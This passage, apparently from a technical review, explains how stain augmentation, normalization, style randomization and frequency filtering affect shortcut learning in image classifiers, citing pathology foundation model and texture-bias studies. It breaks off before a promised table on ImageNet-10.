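Converting images to grayscale removes hue and saturation but not brightness. A pink pixel with RGB values (230, 170, 200) becomes gray level 191, and a purple one with (180, 140, 200) becomes 159, so a network could still tell two hospitals apart by how dark their gray images are.

Stain augmentation varies the two dyes separately. Each layer of dye absorbs a fraction of the light that passes through it, so the effects of the dyes multiply. Taking the negative logarithm of the transmitted share of light gives the optical density, in which they add up. For each pixel,

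$$-\log(I/I_0) = h\,v_H + e\,v_E ,$$

where $I$ holds the pixel's three color values, $I_0$ the values for clear glass, $v_H$ and $v_E$ the absorption colors of the dyes, and $h$ and $e$ their amounts. The program solves for $h$ and $e$, changes each by its own random factor, and converts the result back to ordinary colors. In the version that Tellez, Litjens and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization*, tested, the absorption colors are fixed and the changes go up to 5% in a light setting and 20% in a strong one. Unlike a hue shift, this also alters the difference between nuclei and their surroundings.

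Stain normalization works the other way around and gives all images the same look, both in training and in later use. Reinhard's method matches the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each color channel to those of a template:

$$x' = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\,\sigma_{\text{template}} + \mu_{\text{template}} .$$

Macenko's method estimates the absorption colors of the two dyes in each image, then rebuilds the image with the template's dyes. To estimate the colors, it converts the pixels to optical densities and locates the dyes within the plane where those densities vary most. In causal terms, normalization sets $h_d$ to a fixed value instead of a random one, so it has to infer the original value from each image. Ilse and colleagues note that methods of this kind seem to do worse than random augmentation.

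An image's average color also depends on the tissue it shows. A patch crowded with nuclei is bluer than one of connective tissue from the same laboratory, so matching their averages makes them look more alike than they should, and the first premise fails. As a sign of this, *SemaNorm* (2026) reports that conventional normalization measurably shifts the internal representations of pathology models, even those that are robust to staining, which suggests that normalization alters more than color.

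### Tests at unfamiliar hospitals

Tellez and colleagues compared these methods on four tasks with images from nine laboratories, training 760 networks. All training images came from one hospital, the Radboud center in Nijmegen. One external test set contained lymph node images from Utrecht, which *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) describes as markedly more purple than Radboud's. The table shows each method's area under the ROC curve on that test set and its average rank among 38 combinations across all nine external test sets.

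| Normalization | Augmentation | Utrecht lymph nodes | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Brightness and contrast | 0.177 | 36.2 |
| None | Light stain changes | 0.968 | 1.2 |
| None | Strong stain changes | 0.957 | 8.1 |
| None | Light hue and saturation changes | 0.930 | 17.4 |
| None | Strong hue and saturation changes | 0.973 | 4.7 |
| Grayscale | Brightness and contrast | 0.961 | 12.2 |
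| Macenko | Brightness and contrast | 0.949 | 30.4 |
| Macenko | Strong hue and saturation changes | 0.943 | 13.9 |

Without normalization or color augmentation, the networks did worse than guessing on the Utrecht images. Color augmentation corrected this and reduced performance on images from the training hospital by less than 1%. Normalization wasn't necessary for the best results, and it is slow. Macenko's method took almost two hours for one large slide, whereas augmentation adds no computation once the network is in use.

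The grayscale results fit the calculation with the pink and purple pixels. On images from another hospital, grayscale networks scored 0.820 when their training images varied only in shape and sharpness, and 0.962 when brightness and contrast varied as well. Grayscale still ranked below the best methods that kept color, which Tellez and colleagues take as a sign that color is useful for these tasks.

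The effect of the range is less clear. Strong hue changes ranked well above light ones, as the color wheel example would predict, but strong stain changes ranked below light ones, perhaps because wider changes also disturb useful color.

A learned augmentation method can take its range of colors from real hospitals instead of hand-chosen settings. *Structure-Preserving Multi-Domain Stain Color Augmentation using Style-Transfer with Disentangled Representations* (2021) trained a style-transfer network to recolor tissue images this way. On the Camelyon17 data, the standard deviation of tumor detection scores across unfamiliar hospitals was 0.08 with this method, compared with 0.14 for ordinary color augmentation and 0.22 for geometric changes alone.

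Tellez and colleagues trained on images from only one hospital, so the hospital could not predict the label. Their results therefore show that color augmentation helps a model handle unfamiliar colors, which is related to removing a shortcut but not the same.

Gao and colleagues addressed this question more directly using Camelyon17, whose training images come from three hospitals. Half of each hospital's images contain tumor, so knowing the hospital alone doesn't help predict tumor, but a network can learn a color threshold that works for these three hospitals and fails for a fourth. Their targeted augmentation randomizes stain color but preserves the features that help detect tumor, even though they also vary between hospitals.

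They analyze a linear model with unlimited images from $D$ hospitals that can differ in $p$ ways. If $D < p$, the extra error of ordinary training at a new hospital is at least

$$C\left(1 - \frac{D}{p}\right),$$

where $C$ grows with the importance of the valid features that vary between hospitals. With three hospitals and thirty kinds of difference, this is $0.9\,C$, however many images each hospital supplies. Randomizing everything that varies between hospitals gives an extra error of exactly $C$, because it discards the valid features too. With targeted augmentation the error falls roughly as $(\log D)/D$, but the proof requires many more hospitals than there are valid features of this kind. Three would not be enough, so the theory motivates the method without predicting its results on Camelyon17.

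In the experiment, random stain changes gave 90.5% accuracy at a hospital absent from the training data, compared with 75.3% for the best alternative. The alternatives included general-purpose augmentations and training methods meant to make a network's features independent of the hospital. Some augmentations that mix two images made the results worse, possibly because they also mix cell shapes. The gain was much smaller for CLIP, a large network pretrained on pairs of images and captions. Stain changes raised its accuracy at the new hospital from 96.0% with ordinary fine-tuning to 97.1%.

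Another of their experiments complicates the second premise. To train a model to recognize animals in photographs from fixed cameras, they pasted each animal onto a new background. When they drew backgrounds from all cameras, regardless of species, the F1 score at new cameras (a measure that combines missed animals and false alarms) was 34.7%. It rose to 36.5% when they drew backgrounds only from cameras that had recorded the same species. This makes the background depend on the label, but it preserves the habitat, which is valid evidence of the species. The independence requirement therefore applies only to the part of the background that is a shortcut.

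### Hospital signatures in pathology foundation models

Many developers in pathology now start with a foundation model, a large network trained on many unlabeled slides, and train only a small classifier on the activations it computes for each image patch. Few could repeat the foundation model's training with different augmentations. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* gives the example of UNI, whose training required more than 100,000 slides and 32 graphics processors.

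The activations of pathology foundation models still clearly encode which hospital an image came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten of these models on 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five medical centers. A linear classifier could identify the center from the activations with 93 to 99% accuracy. For one model, Phikon-v2, accuracy was 99.3% for the center and 83.0% for the cancer type.

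They also measured whether similar activations indicate similar biology. For every patch, they found the $k = 50$ patches with the closest activations and computed the robustness index

$$R_k = \frac{\text{number of neighbors with the same cancer type}}{\text{number of neighbors from the same center}},$$

with both counts summed over all patches. A neighbor that shares both counts on both sides, so activations that clustered perfectly by type and center together would give 1. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2, and Phikon-v2 had 0.74. A high index doesn't mean that the trace is gone, since a linear classifier still identified the center from Virchow2's activations with about 96% accuracy.

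The trace also affected errors. When a classifier based on Phikon-v2 chose the wrong cancer type, the closest patch of that type came from the same center as the misclassified patch in more than 95% of cases. If the center made no difference, this would happen in about 20%.

In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) tested whether stain normalization removes the trace by applying Reinhard's and Macenko's methods to the patches before passing them to nine models. For most models, a linear classifier could still tell two Dutch hospitals apart with over 97% accuracy, and five sources of lung cancer slides with over 80%. Methods that compare distances between activations lost more of the signal than the linear classifier did, so normalization seems to remove the dominant part of the signal and leave subtler traces.

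They then trained cancer classifiers on data in which the hospital predicted the label to varying degrees, and tested them on patches with the correlation reversed. With balanced training data, accuracy was above 90%. When all the cancer came from one hospital and all the healthy tissue from the other, accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing, in some cases to around 20%. Normalization helped but left accuracy below 50%. This is a severe test, because a classifier can fit those training labels equally well using the hospital or the cells. But if normalization had removed every trace of the hospital and kept the tissue intact, the classifier could only have used the cells. Accuracy also dropped significantly at a correlation of 83%, where the cells predict the training labels better than the hospital does.

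*Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) found a similar failure with Reinhard's method. Under a perfect correlation, several models had an area under the ROC curve close to zero, meaning they ranked almost every healthy patch above almost every cancerous one. Macenko's method did better. The paper attributes the failure to color statistics that remain after normalization. Hospitals also cut tissue differently and use different scanners, and no color transformation corrects for all of these differences.

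Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, extended the measurements to 20 models with a benchmark called PathoROB. The benchmark covers 28 biological classes from 34 centers, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and that no model was fully robust. These scores are not comparable with the earlier ratio, which can exceed 1. Models with more training data tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.692. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues also combined stain normalization with batch correction, which adjusts the activations to reduce differences between centers, but this didn't eliminate the loss of accuracy across centers.

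A model can encode which hospital a slide came from without a classifier relying on that information. In the experiment with reversed correlations, newer models such as UNI and Virchow encoded the hospital more strongly than older ones, but their predictions were somewhat more stable at moderate correlations. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* reports encouraging robustness for several foundation models on soft tissue tumors when staining and scanner were varied under controlled conditions. Including a few slides with varied staining in the training data improved robustness further.

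Such slides come close to the intervention that augmentation simulates, because the biology stays the same while the laboratory changes its appearance. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses matched images of this kind to fine-tune foundation models. This doesn't require a formula for the cue, but someone has to stain or scan the tissue again. Other methods suppress the color cast in the model's activations, and Delzer and Bender tested some of them on the pink and purple hospital images.

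de Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove the hospital from a finished model without bias. Patients differ between hospitals, so the directions in latent space that represent the hospital probably overlap with those that represent disease.

### When color is valid evidence

Many birds and flowers differ from related species mainly in color, and dermatologists look at the colors of a skin lesion when they check for melanoma. Randomizing hue over its full range would remove this evidence along with any color shortcut.

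Randomizing color can remove useful information before anyone has chosen a task. In self-supervised learning, a network learns from unlabeled images, often by producing similar activations for differently altered versions of the same image. If color jitter is one of the alterations, the network learns to ignore color. *Planckian Jitter* (2022) argues that this harms tasks that depend on color, and proposes a jitter based on Planck's law, which describes the light a hot object emits. As the object gets hotter, its light changes from reddish through white to bluish. Daylight and the light from many lamps are close to this range of colors.

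A program can imitate a change in lighting by multiplying the red, green and blue values by different factors. For example, a yellow petal with the values (230, 200, 40) has a hue of 51°. Under a slightly bluer light, with factors of 0.9, 1 and 1.15, its values become (207, 200, 46) and its hue becomes 57°. The petal is still yellow, whereas a hue shift of 180° would turn it blue.

*Planckian Jitter* reports improvements on various tasks in which an object's own color matters but the light source doesn't. It reports significant further gains from combining the activations of networks trained with different kinds of jitter, which gives a classifier access to both color and shape.

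Realistic jitter suits a shortcut that comes from lighting, for example if someone photographed one class outdoors and the other under a lamp. It may not cover the difference between pink and purple tissue, which comes partly from the dyes. Stain augmentation is the equivalent for stained tissue, since it also limits the changes to those the physical process could plausibly produce.

Limiting the range of hue shifts reduces the loss of useful color information but doesn't eliminate it. If a program shifts all hues by up to ±10°, two species whose hues differ by more than 20° remain fully distinguishable. For two species only 5° apart, the formula $\Delta/(2w)$ gives 25%, so hue no longer identifies the species in three out of four images. The same calculation applies to a 5° tint from a camera, because the shift changes the hues of the tint and the plumage equally. Any uniform shift preserves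 the differences between hues within an image, so a network can still detect several colors in one lesion or compare the lesion with the surrounding skin. A gray sky, however, provides no reference hue for a bird.

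## Does randomizing style stop a model from relying on texture?

Shifting the colors of a photograph doesn't change the texture of the cat's fur. Randomizing texture too requires repainting the image, for instance by giving each training image the look of an unrelated picture while keeping its layout, which is called style randomization. It rests on the same three premises as random tinting, and the hardest to satisfy is again that the change must preserve everything the task needs.

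*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines a texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout. Elephant skin is a texture because one patch of it looks much like another. A picture full of bottles is also a texture, though each bottle has its own shape and isn't a texture by itself. The paper defines an object's shape as all the contours that describe its three-dimensional form, including those inside its outline.

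### A cat with the skin of an elephant

The cue-conflict test measures which of the two a network follows. Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer to combine a photograph of an object from one class, such as a cat, with a texture from another, such as elephant skin. They made 1,280 of these images from 16 classes, using only objects and textures that all four of their networks recognized separately. The answer "cat" counts as a shape decision and "elephant" as a texture decision. Any other answer is left out of the score:

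$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}} .$$

Human observers had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks, trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, scored between 17.2% and 42.9%. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, scored 22.1%.

A network's shape bias can rise without the network getting much better at recognizing shapes. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) reports shape and texture decisions separately. An ordinary ResNet-50 chose the shape in 11.7% of the images and the texture in 48.4%. Its shape bias was therefore 19.5%, which leaves out the 40% of images where it chose neither. Training with a filter that emphasizes edges raised the shape bias to 24.8%, but shape decisions rose by only 1.1 percentage points while texture decisions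 fell by 9.5.

### Training on paintings

Geirhos and colleagues built a training set, Stylized-ImageNet, by giving every ImageNet photograph the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. The choice did not depend on the photograph's class, so the brushstrokes and colors do not predict the label, while the large contours mostly survive. Each photograph received only one painting, so the network saw it in the same style every time, whereas color jitter changes an image each time the network sees it.

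Training ResNet-50 on these images raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%. The researchers also trained networks that can only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels, and the results suggest that local texture was no longer a useful cue. Such a network's five best guesses included the correct class for 70.0% of images on ordinary ImageNet but only 10.0% on Stylized-ImageNet. A ResNet-50, which can use the whole image, reached 79.0% on Stylized-ImageNet.

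The drop in accuracy depended on whether the training included ordinary photographs. The corruption error in the table summarizes mistakes on images with noise, blur, weather effects and similar distortions, so lower is better.

| Training images for ResNet-50 | Accuracy on ImageNet | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6% | 69.3 |
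| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.7% | 73.8 |

The network trained only on paintings lost 16 points on ordinary photographs, even though its starting weights had been learned on such photographs. Adding the original images to the training set recovered most of this loss, and a final round of training on ImageNet removed the rest. But when a dataset contains a texture shortcut, the texture still predicts the label in the original images, so the mixed training set only weakens the correlation.

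*Increasing Shape Bias in ImageNet-Trained Networks Using Transfer Learning and Domain-Adversarial Methods* (Brochu, 2019) repeated the procedure on four datasets and added a training objective meant to increase shape bias further. The resulting networks were more shape-biased and more robust, but not more accurate.

### Swapping the statistics of channels

The program that made Stylized-ImageNet uses adaptive instance normalization, which Huang and Belongie introduced in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization* (2017). A convolutional layer consists of channels, each of which records how strongly one filter responds at every position in the image. Let $x$ be a channel's responses to the photograph and $y$ its responses to the painting, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over all positions. The method computes

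$$\text{AdaIN}(x,y) = \sigma(y)\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \mu(y).$$

This is Reinhard's stain normalization applied to filter responses instead of color values. *Artistic Neural Style Transfer Algorithms with Activation Smoothing* (2024) describes the full method. The first few layers of a pretrained network turn the photograph and the painting into channels, the formula gives the photograph's channels the painting's statistics, and a second network trained for this purpose turns the result back into an image.

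A developer can skip the last step and alter the statistics inside the classifier while it trains. MixStyle, which Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization with MixStyle*, proposed, mixes the statistics of two training images $x$ and $\tilde x$ in the network's early layers:

$$x' = \big(\lambda\sigma(x)+(1-\lambda)\sigma(\tilde x)\big)\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \lambda\mu(x)+(1-\lambda)\mu(\tilde x),$$

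where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The label stays that of $x$. The method adds no parameters and leaves the loss as it is. An extension in Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), *MixStyle Neural Networks for Domain Generalization and Adaptation*, also draws on unlabeled images by giving them provisional labels.

Mixing may not cover the cue's whole range. Suppose a texture shortcut appears only in one channel's mean, which is 0 in one class and 1 in the other, and $\lambda$ is uniform between 0 and 1. If the program picks the second image at random from both classes, half of the pairs come from the same class, and their mean stays at 0 or 1. In the other half, the mean is uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the class. The mean still identifies the class of half the images, so a network that uses it can be right 75% of the time. Always pairing images from different classes would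 reduce this to 50%. Zhou and colleagues mix images across domains, which helps in a similar way if the texture differs between domains.

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) avoid this problem in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* by replacing the statistics with random numbers, drawing the new standard deviation between 0.1 and 1 and the new mean between −1 and 1. They compare this with style blending, Nam and colleagues' earlier method, which mixes statistics between images much as MixStyle does. The table shows how many of 400 cue-conflict images a small network classified by shape.

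| Training images | Statistics unchanged | Blended | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 63 | 82 | 86 |
| Stylized and ordinary | 144 | 155 | 156 |
| Edge maps and ordinary | 155 | 166 | 193 |

On ordinary photographs, random statistics added 23 shape decisions, while stylized images without any change to the statistics added 81. The feature-level methods take much less computation than repainting the images, but by this measure they can't replace it. The best result came from combining random statistics with edge maps, which are black-and-white drawings of an image's contours with no texture. Even then, the network classified fewer than half of the images by shape.

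Two other methods change what the network has to predict. Style-agnostic networks, also from Nam and colleagues, add a second classifier trained to predict the class from style alone, and train the earlier layers to make it fail. Shape-texture debiased training gives each cue-conflict image a label divided between its shape class and its texture class. The divided label suits tasks where both cues are valid evidence, but if texture is a shortcut, it would reward the network for using texture.

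### Textures that channel statistics miss

The mean and standard deviation of a filter's response describe how strongly it responds on average and how much the response varies across the image. They don't show where the filter responds or whether two filters respond in the same places.

Suppose one channel responds to vertical stripes and another to horizontal ones, with a response of 1 where the stripes are present and 0 elsewhere. One fabric has crossed vertical and horizontal stripes on half of its surface and is plain on the other half. A second fabric has vertical stripes on one half and horizontal stripes on the other. Both channels have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on both fabrics, so these statistics are identical even though the textures look different.

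The average product of the two channels does distinguish the fabrics, since it is 0.5 for the first and 0 for the second. Geirhos and colleagues made their cue-conflict images with an older, slower style-transfer method that matches such averages for all pairs of channels. Adaptive instance normalization and MixStyle only rescale and shift each channel separately, so the correlation between the two channels stays at +1 for the first fabric and −1 for the second, whatever the new statistics are. If the two fabrics predict the class, later layers can still use this correlation.

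Randomizing style also fails to disrupt textures that are too coarse for the layer where it is applied. Filters in the early layers respond to only a few pixels, so their averages can describe film grain or fine stripes but not a shelf full of bottles. Each channel also has one mean for the whole image, so the new statistics apply equally to a leopard and the grass around it. The model can still use the contrast between the two, as it can after a uniform hue shift.

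Channel statistics can contain valid evidence too. Changing an average can obscure how crowded the cell nuclei in a tissue section are, as stain normalization can.

### Where the preference comes from

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the preference for texture comes from the ImageNet training data rather than the network's design. Hermann and colleagues agree that the design matters little, but found that much of the preference depends on how developers usually alter the images during training. Developers typically cut out a random part of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarge it. Such a crop often cuts through the object's outline but keeps much of its texture. Using a central crop instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%, but lowered its accuracy by 5.9 points.

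They then added ordinary augmentations one after another, without any paintings.

| Cumulative changes | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Color distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| More frequent augmentation | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% |

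The first three changes almost doubled the shape bias while lowering accuracy by less than one point. Beyond that, every gain in shape bias came with a larger loss of accuracy. The final network also recognized more hand-drawn sketches of the ImageNet classes, 30.5% compared with 22.4%. Developers can therefore use simple tools to reduce a model's reliance on texture, though these tools did not raise shape bias to the 81% achieved by training on paintings.

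The networks also contained information about shape that they didn't use. Hermann and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the activations of finished networks to identify either the shape or the texture of cue-conflict images. At ResNet-50's last convolutional stage, the classifiers picked the correct shape out of 16 in 66.2% of cases and the correct texture in 80.9%. In AlexNet, an older network, shape was easier to recover than texture (77.9% against 65.6%). In both networks, shape accuracy fell in the layers after that.

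Mummadi and colleagues took a network trained on ordinary photographs and retrained only the scale and shift of its normalization layers on stylized images. This raised its shape bias considerably, which suggests that the network had already learned shape features but given them little weight.

### Does shape bias make networks robust?

Geirhos and colleagues attributed the lower corruption error to reliance on shape, reasoning that noise and rain distort textures more than outlines. Mummadi and colleagues tested whether shape bias explained the lower error. Training on edge maps gave more shape bias than training on stylized photographs, but didn't consistently help with corrupted images. Painting styles onto the edge maps gave the most shape bias. They got the best results on corrupted images only after blending the original photographs back in, which strongly reduced the shape bias.

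Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles makes networks robust and that shape bias is a byproduct. The original results fit this conclusion. The network trained only on Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81% but a slightly higher corruption error than the ordinary network, and the large improvement came only when ordinary photographs were added to the training data. Mummadi and colleagues used just 20 ImageNet classes and a small network, so the size of these effects may differ in other settings. But their finding means that better results on noisy or blurred images are not evidence that a model has stopped relying on texture.

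### Are these networks biased toward texture at all?

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object to the cue-conflict test. The transferred textures also carry color and pieces of contour, so a "texture" decision may depend on those cues instead. The texture fills the background as well as the object, which gives a network more evidence for the texture class than for the shape class. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them toward shape.

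Geirhos and colleagues ran control experiments relevant to the last two points. When they told participants to ignore the shape and click on the texture, people still showed a substantial shape bias, which the icons alone probably don't explain. In another control, they filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white. The networks' texture bias was weaker on these images, as expected if the textured background had inflated it. Geirhos and colleagues consider these images harder to interpret because shape and texture are less clearly distinct in them.

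Burgert and colleagues propose weakening one feature at a time and measuring how much accuracy remains. To reduce texture, they apply a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. To disrupt shape, they cut the image into a grid and shuffle the pieces. A 3-by-3 grid breaks up the overall form, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up parts such as a face. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on unaltered images. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and processes each one using information from all the others, instead of sliding filters across the image.

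| | Texture reduced | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| Vision transformer | 92.1% | 93.0% | 63.6% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% |

The 6-by-6 shuffle did by far the most damage to the basic ResNet-50, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. But the comparison is uneven, because in their own measurements on ImageNet photographs, the shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape, while a smoothing filter nearly identical to the one they tested left about half of the texture. A filter that removed four fifths of the texture might have done much more damage, although it would also have blurred the contours. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods reduce a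 feature without fully removing it and can introduce artifacts, such as the edges between shuffled pieces.

Part of the disagreement is about what "texture" means. Geirhos and colleagues call a picture crammed with bottles a texture, while Burgert and colleagues count the outline of each bottle as local shape. Both sets of results are consistent with a network that recognizes parts a few dozen pixels wide and depends little on how those parts are arranged. Style randomization changes these parts as well as surfaces, because repainting often distorts small contours.

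Burgert and colleagues also compared types of images and found that ResNet-50 relied most on local shape for everyday photographs and more on color for medical images. For aerial and satellite images, it relied more on texture, perhaps because fields and residential areas are texture-like patterns. Randomizing style would remove valid evidence from those images. Burgert and colleagues also cite Lucieri and colleagues, who studied skin lesions and warned that pushing networks toward shape may be counterproductive in medicine.

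### Vision transformers and models trained with language

The modern ResNet-50 and the plain vision transformer have similar profiles in the table, so training seems to matter at least as much as architecture. Hermann and colleagues reached a similar conclusion earlier by comparing ResNet-50 with a version that used local attention instead of convolutions. The two models had shape biases of 23.2% and 20.2%.

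CLIP, which learned from pictures and their captions, came closest to the human results. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) also found that language guidance made image networks rely much more on shape when tested on cue-conflict images based on a smaller version of ImageNet.

However, the answer can depend on the test. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) reports that the original cue-conflict images show no clear preference for shape in OpenCLIP, a family of openly available CLIP models. The paper treats this as a failure of the test and proposes another benchmark that measures sensitivity to shape and texture separately. On that benchmark, models more sensitive to either cue tended to be more accurate on ImageNet. A low texture score is therefore a sensible goal only if the texture is a shortcut.

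*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested whether the activations of vision transformers distinguish an object from its background. In several models, randomizing the textures did not affect this distinction, so shape was sufficient to make it. However, according to the paper, the models may still use texture at other times.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) gives a reason not to expect too much from shape bias. It altered small photographs so heavily that, by its measure, none of the original texture remained, but some edges survived and the attacked network still named the right class. If shape bias helped, a vision transformer should have recognized these images better than a second convolutional network did. Relative to its accuracy on unaltered images, it did 8 to 11 percentage points worse.

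### One shortcut down, another up

Images often contain several shortcuts at once. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that correcting one can increase a network's reliance on another. They discovered that many ImageNet training images of cardboard cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, but no carton images in the validation set do. Adding a similar watermark to every validation image reduced ResNet-50's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, but made it better at recognizing cartons.

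They then tested corrections by retraining only the last layer of a ResNet-50. The table compares ordinary retraining, retraining with stylized images, and their own method, Last Layer Ensemble. All values are percentages or differences in percentage points.

| | Ordinary | Stylized | Last Layer Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 76.4 | 75.9 | 76.3 |
| Drop on stylized images | 69.4 | 64.0 | 61.0 |
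| Drop on watermarked images | 25.4 | 25.9 | 6.2 |
| Carton gain from the watermark | 30 | 36 | 10 |
| Drop when backgrounds no longer match | 5.2 | 5.7 | 3.8 |

Training on stylized images slightly reduced reliance on texture but increased reliance on the watermark and the background. Li and colleagues explain that stylization keeps the watermark visible or makes it stand out more. The increases are small, though. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so a 6-point rise for cartons amounts to three images.

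Reweighting the existing features in the last layer raised accuracy on stylized images only from about 7% to 12%, a much smaller gain than training the whole network on paintings produced.

The watermark affected a ResNet-50 trained entirely on Stylized-ImageNet more than the ordinary network by one measure and less by another. It raised the style-trained network's carton accuracy by 52 points, compared with 40 for the ordinary network. But the style-trained network's overall accuracy fell by 17.3 points, compared with 26.7 for the ordinary one. Its drop was smaller even as a proportion of its starting accuracy, which was lower, at 60.1%.

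The effect is much clearer in UrbanCars, a dataset that Li and colleagues made by pasting city and country cars onto backgrounds and adding another object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the car's class in 95% of the training images. A model trained in the ordinary way lost about 15 points of accuracy when only the background was unusual. Balancing the training data using labels for the added object removed the reliance on that object but increased the loss from unusual backgrounds to 60 points. These cues are localized, but a network could similarly turn from texture to color because the uncorrected cue still predicts the label.

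Last Layer Ensemble trains a separate last layer for each type of altered image (stylized, watermarked or given a new background) and one for unaltered images. Another classifier estimates which alteration a new image most resembles and uses that estimate to weight the layers' predictions. With separate layers, no single layer has to learn from alterations that interfere with each other. The method reduced reliance on texture, watermarks and backgrounds, but the developer has to know the types of shortcut in advance and have an augmentation for each.

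Adding a second shortcut doesn't always worsen performance. In *MiMu*'s (2025) experiments, a network trained on data with a strong and a weak shortcut sometimes performed better than with one of them alone but worse than with the other, possibly because the weak shortcut reduced its reliance on the strong one. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) points out that any collection of image edits covers only some of the shortcuts in real data, and that the field has lacked a theory of when correcting those shortcuts will make a model rely more on the rest.

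## Can frequency shortcuts be removed by altering the image spectrum?

A scanner's ripple can cover every pixel of an image and still be a single wave. Editing the image's waves instead of its pixels may then remove the ripple and leave almost everything else in place. The Fourier transform makes this possible. Its component $F(u,v)$ at each frequency is a complex number with a real part $R$ and an imaginary part $I$, which give the amplitude and the phase:

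$$A(u,v) = \sqrt{R^2 + I^2}, \qquad P(u,v) = \operatorname{atan2}(I, R).$$

Adding up the waves restores the image:

$$x(m,n) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{u,v} A(u,v)\,\cos\!\big(2\pi(um/M + vn/N) + P(u,v)\big).$$

The amplitude sets the height of each wave, and the phase sets where its crests fall. The frequency-zero component is constant across the image, and its amplitude is the sum of all pixel values. For a color image, a program transforms the red, green and blue channels separately.

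### A stripe across eight pixels

Take a row of eight pixels, numbered 0 to 7, and a faint stripe that adds 0.5 to the even-numbered pixels and subtracts 0.5 from the odd ones. The stripe changes the coefficient at the highest frequency, $u=4$, by

$$\sum_{n=0}^{7} 0.5\,(-1)^n e^{-2\pi i\,4n/8} = \sum_{n=0}^{7} 0.5\,(-1)^n(-1)^n = 4 .$$

The stripe's contributions cancel at the other seven frequencies. A mask would have to cover the whole row to remove the stripe, but setting one coefficient to zero removes it whatever its height.

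This also removes anything else the row contains at that frequency. Suppose the row is otherwise black except for a speck of height 1 at pixel 2. The speck adds 1 to the same coefficient, raising it to 5. Setting the coefficient to zero removes the stripe, but it lowers the speck to 0.875 and leaves a ripple of 0.125 in the other pixels. A fabric with real one-pixel stripes would lose its pattern completely. Someone who knew the exact height and position of the artifact could subtract 4 instead and keep the speck intact.

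The damage is much smaller in a large image. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 coefficients per channel, so deleting one or two hardly affects a speck. But real ripples rarely fit a whole number of periods into the image. When they don't, the ripple spreads over neighboring frequencies, and the filter has to delete more of them. The developer also has to filter the training images and every image in later use. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Krishnamachari and colleagues, trained only on unfiltered images, lost most of its accuracy on filtered ones.

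### Searching for the frequencies a network uses

A filter is only useful if the developer knows which frequencies to delete. *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to find them. It defines a "frequency shortcut" as a small set of frequencies that a network relies on to recognize a class. This definition covers more than invalid cues, since the frequencies of a zebra's stripes are partly valid evidence that the image shows a zebra.

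Their search removes one frequency at a time from all images of a class and records how much the network's loss rises. The 5% of frequencies with the largest rises form the class's dominant frequency map. The researchers then remove all frequencies outside this map from every test image. They count how many images of the class the network still recognizes and how many images of other classes it now assigns to this one. If both counts are high, they conclude that the network uses a frequency shortcut.

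They applied this to ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. In the table, the first number is the percentage of the class's own filtered images that the network recognized. The second is the percentage of other classes' filtered images that it assigned to the class. AutoAugment and AugMix are general-purpose combinations of image alterations.

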